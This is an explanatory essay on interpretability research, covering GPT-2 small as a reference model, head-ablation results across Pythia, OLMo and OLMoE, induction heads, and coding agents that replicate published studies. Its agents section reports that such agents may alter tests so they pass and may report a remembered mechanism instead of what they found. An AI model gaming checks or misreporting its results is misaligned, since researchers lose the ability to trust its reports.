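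In September 2025 Nanda still advised beginners to practise activation patching and SAEs on GPT-2 small before moving to a newer model for research. Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (2026) shows that ARENA's exercises in August 2026 still included a full set on name completion, alongside newer ones on tools such as activation oracles.

The gap in ability between GPT-2 small and the models people worry about has grown very large. The strongest public models in December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4, work as agents and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. GPT-2 small can read at most 1,024 tokens, or two to three pages of text. It cannot reliably follow an instruction, let alone use a tool, check its own work or keep to a plan. Researchers therefore can't use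 it to study how a model decides to hide a mistake from its user.

This gap is one reason interpretability researchers have changed what they work on. Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes his team's move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and towards safety problems that the team can test on current models. Even current open-weight models are stand-ins, because the companies behind the three strongest models keep the weights private.

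Phages evolve, but new kinds don't come out every few months and make the old ones uninteresting. The questions people ask about them have changed, though. Doctors are again interested in using phages to treat infections that resist antibiotics, and T4 is a doubtful reference for that purpose. It infected all three laboratory strains that Subedi and Barr tried, but only three of the eight disease-causing ones. Huang and colleagues wanted results that would apply to many phages, so they added two from outside the T set, both without tails and one with RNA instead of DNA. The T phages have therefore become less representative too, but over several decades and because people wanted to use phages for a different purpose.

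### What carries over to a new model

If a reference model is useful for only a few years, its value depends on what researchers can reuse on later models. The numbers of particular heads are the least reusable. Trott points out that the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect head 1 to do the same job even in two models with the same design and data. An SAE's dictionary is nearly as hard to transfer, except to a model closely related to the one it was trained on.

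Methods are superseded less quickly than models. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) applied one procedure to three models that each use about 1 billion parameters per token: Pythia, OLMo and the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE. The procedure selects attention heads by where they attend, replaces their output with its average, and checks whether the model gets worse. As a control, Xu disabled the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers, in ten separate draws.

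The procedure worked on all three models, but it didn't find the same circuit. The table shows how many percentage points each model's accuracy at name completion changed when Xu disabled heads of a given type. Before that, the models scored 90.4%, 87.8% and 58.6%.

| Where the disabled heads attend | Pythia | OLMo | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The previous token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| The right name, like name movers | +7 | −17 | −18 |
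| The repeated name, like S-inhibition heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |

Xu also tested three other tasks, such as continuing a series of days or numbers. No two of the 12 task-model combinations had the same main type of head with a similar effect.

The models may be more alike than the table suggests. Pythia may still use name movers, even though disabling the heads that attend to the right name slightly helped it. When Xu also disabled the heads that attend to the repeated name, accuracy fell to 37.6% and the model gave the wrong name a higher logit on average. The two groups can apparently cover for each other to some extent, as backup heads do in GPT-2 small. In OLMoE, disabling the heads that attend to the repeated name didn't change accuracy but cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. By one measure or the other, these heads seem to matter in all three models. The huge effect of the previous-token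 heads in Pythia is harder to interpret, because many of them are in early layers, where damage can affect everything the model does.

A 2023 study of Chinchilla, a much larger model from DeepMind, had similarly mixed results. Xu infers from it that different models use different heads for the same task, and Venkatesh says it gave mixed evidence on whether circuit analysis works at that scale.

Induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, are the best example of a concept that has outlived the models in which people found it. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes heads in Qwen2.5 that identify which hidden context a sequence comes from and help the induction heads use it. The paper repeats part of the study on Gemma 2, Llama 3.2, SmolLM3 and Qwen3. All four had induction heads that improved as the sequence went on, and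 heads that encoded the hidden context. Disabling the context-encoding heads made the induction heads less accurate. These models come from four developers, so their agreement is better evidence than agreement among four sizes of Pythia would be.

Trott suggests two reasons why induction heads have lasted. First, their job is defined by the tokens themselves, and finding an earlier occurrence of the same token is an obvious way to improve predictions of the next one, so they are useful under almost any training recipe. Second, they may also match things that are similar but not identical, which could help explain how a model learns from examples in its prompt, although researchers disagree about how large a part they play. "The indirect object", by contrast, is a category from grammar, and there is no particular reason for a model to develop a separate mechanism for it. If Trott is right,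 researchers can reasonably guess which findings will last before testing them on the next model.

An experiment's design can outlast the technique it was first used with. Patching a single prediction explains little about a reasoning model's long answer. *New ARENA material* includes exercises on a method that applies the logic of patching to the written reasoning. The experimenter makes the model rewrite one step, lets it continue from there many times, and compares the answers. If 90 of 100 continuations reach the right answer with the original step 12, but only 40 of 100 do with a new version, step 12 mattered. As in the Colosseum example, the experimenter compares an original run with an altered one, but the unit is a sentence instead of a layer.

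GPT-2 small is also still useful as a test case. *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes how researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire checked a new tool, the cross-layer transcoder, by training it on GPT-2 small and looking for a mechanism that others had already worked out. The model's age helps here because some of its mechanisms are already known. A tool that misses one of them has a problem, although a tool that finds it may still fail on a modern model.

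### Repeating old analyses with AI agents

Researchers have stayed with old models partly because repeating a study on a new one took weeks of work. Repeating a study is quickly becoming easier. Lin, Chanin and Hanna wrote in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (April 2026) that starting an interpretability project often took just a few dollars and a good prompt. They describe instructions and templates by Zach Goldfine that let a coding agent repeat a published study on another model, sometimes on a laptop. Goldfine, who was still learning the field from ARENA's course, used them to repeat an Anthropic study of emotion concepts on six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 billion to 9 billion parameters.

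New interpretability tools are also becoming easier to make. Neuronpedia's SAEs for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 are credited to one person, David Chanin, whereas the first Gemma Scope took a large team at Google.

There is much less evidence that the agents' results are right. Goldfine called the six-model study a draft, and Lin and colleagues still hoped to see the system compared with replications by people. *New ARENA material* cautions that agents write decent first versions of experiments but, when told to improve them, may alter the tests so that they pass. An agent can also recall the published answer, as Claude did with the name-completion circuit, and this can bias it toward reporting the old mechanism in a new model. Barez and colleagues report that current tools for examining a model's internals give such agents no clear advantage.

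Controls like Xu's offer some protection. If disabling ten random sets of heads does as much damage as disabling the supposed circuit, the agent has not found a circuit, regardless of what it remembers. Running such controls used to multiply the work, but agents can now do it with little effort. Someone still has to check that the agent ran them honestly, and a newly released model has no earlier study to compare with.
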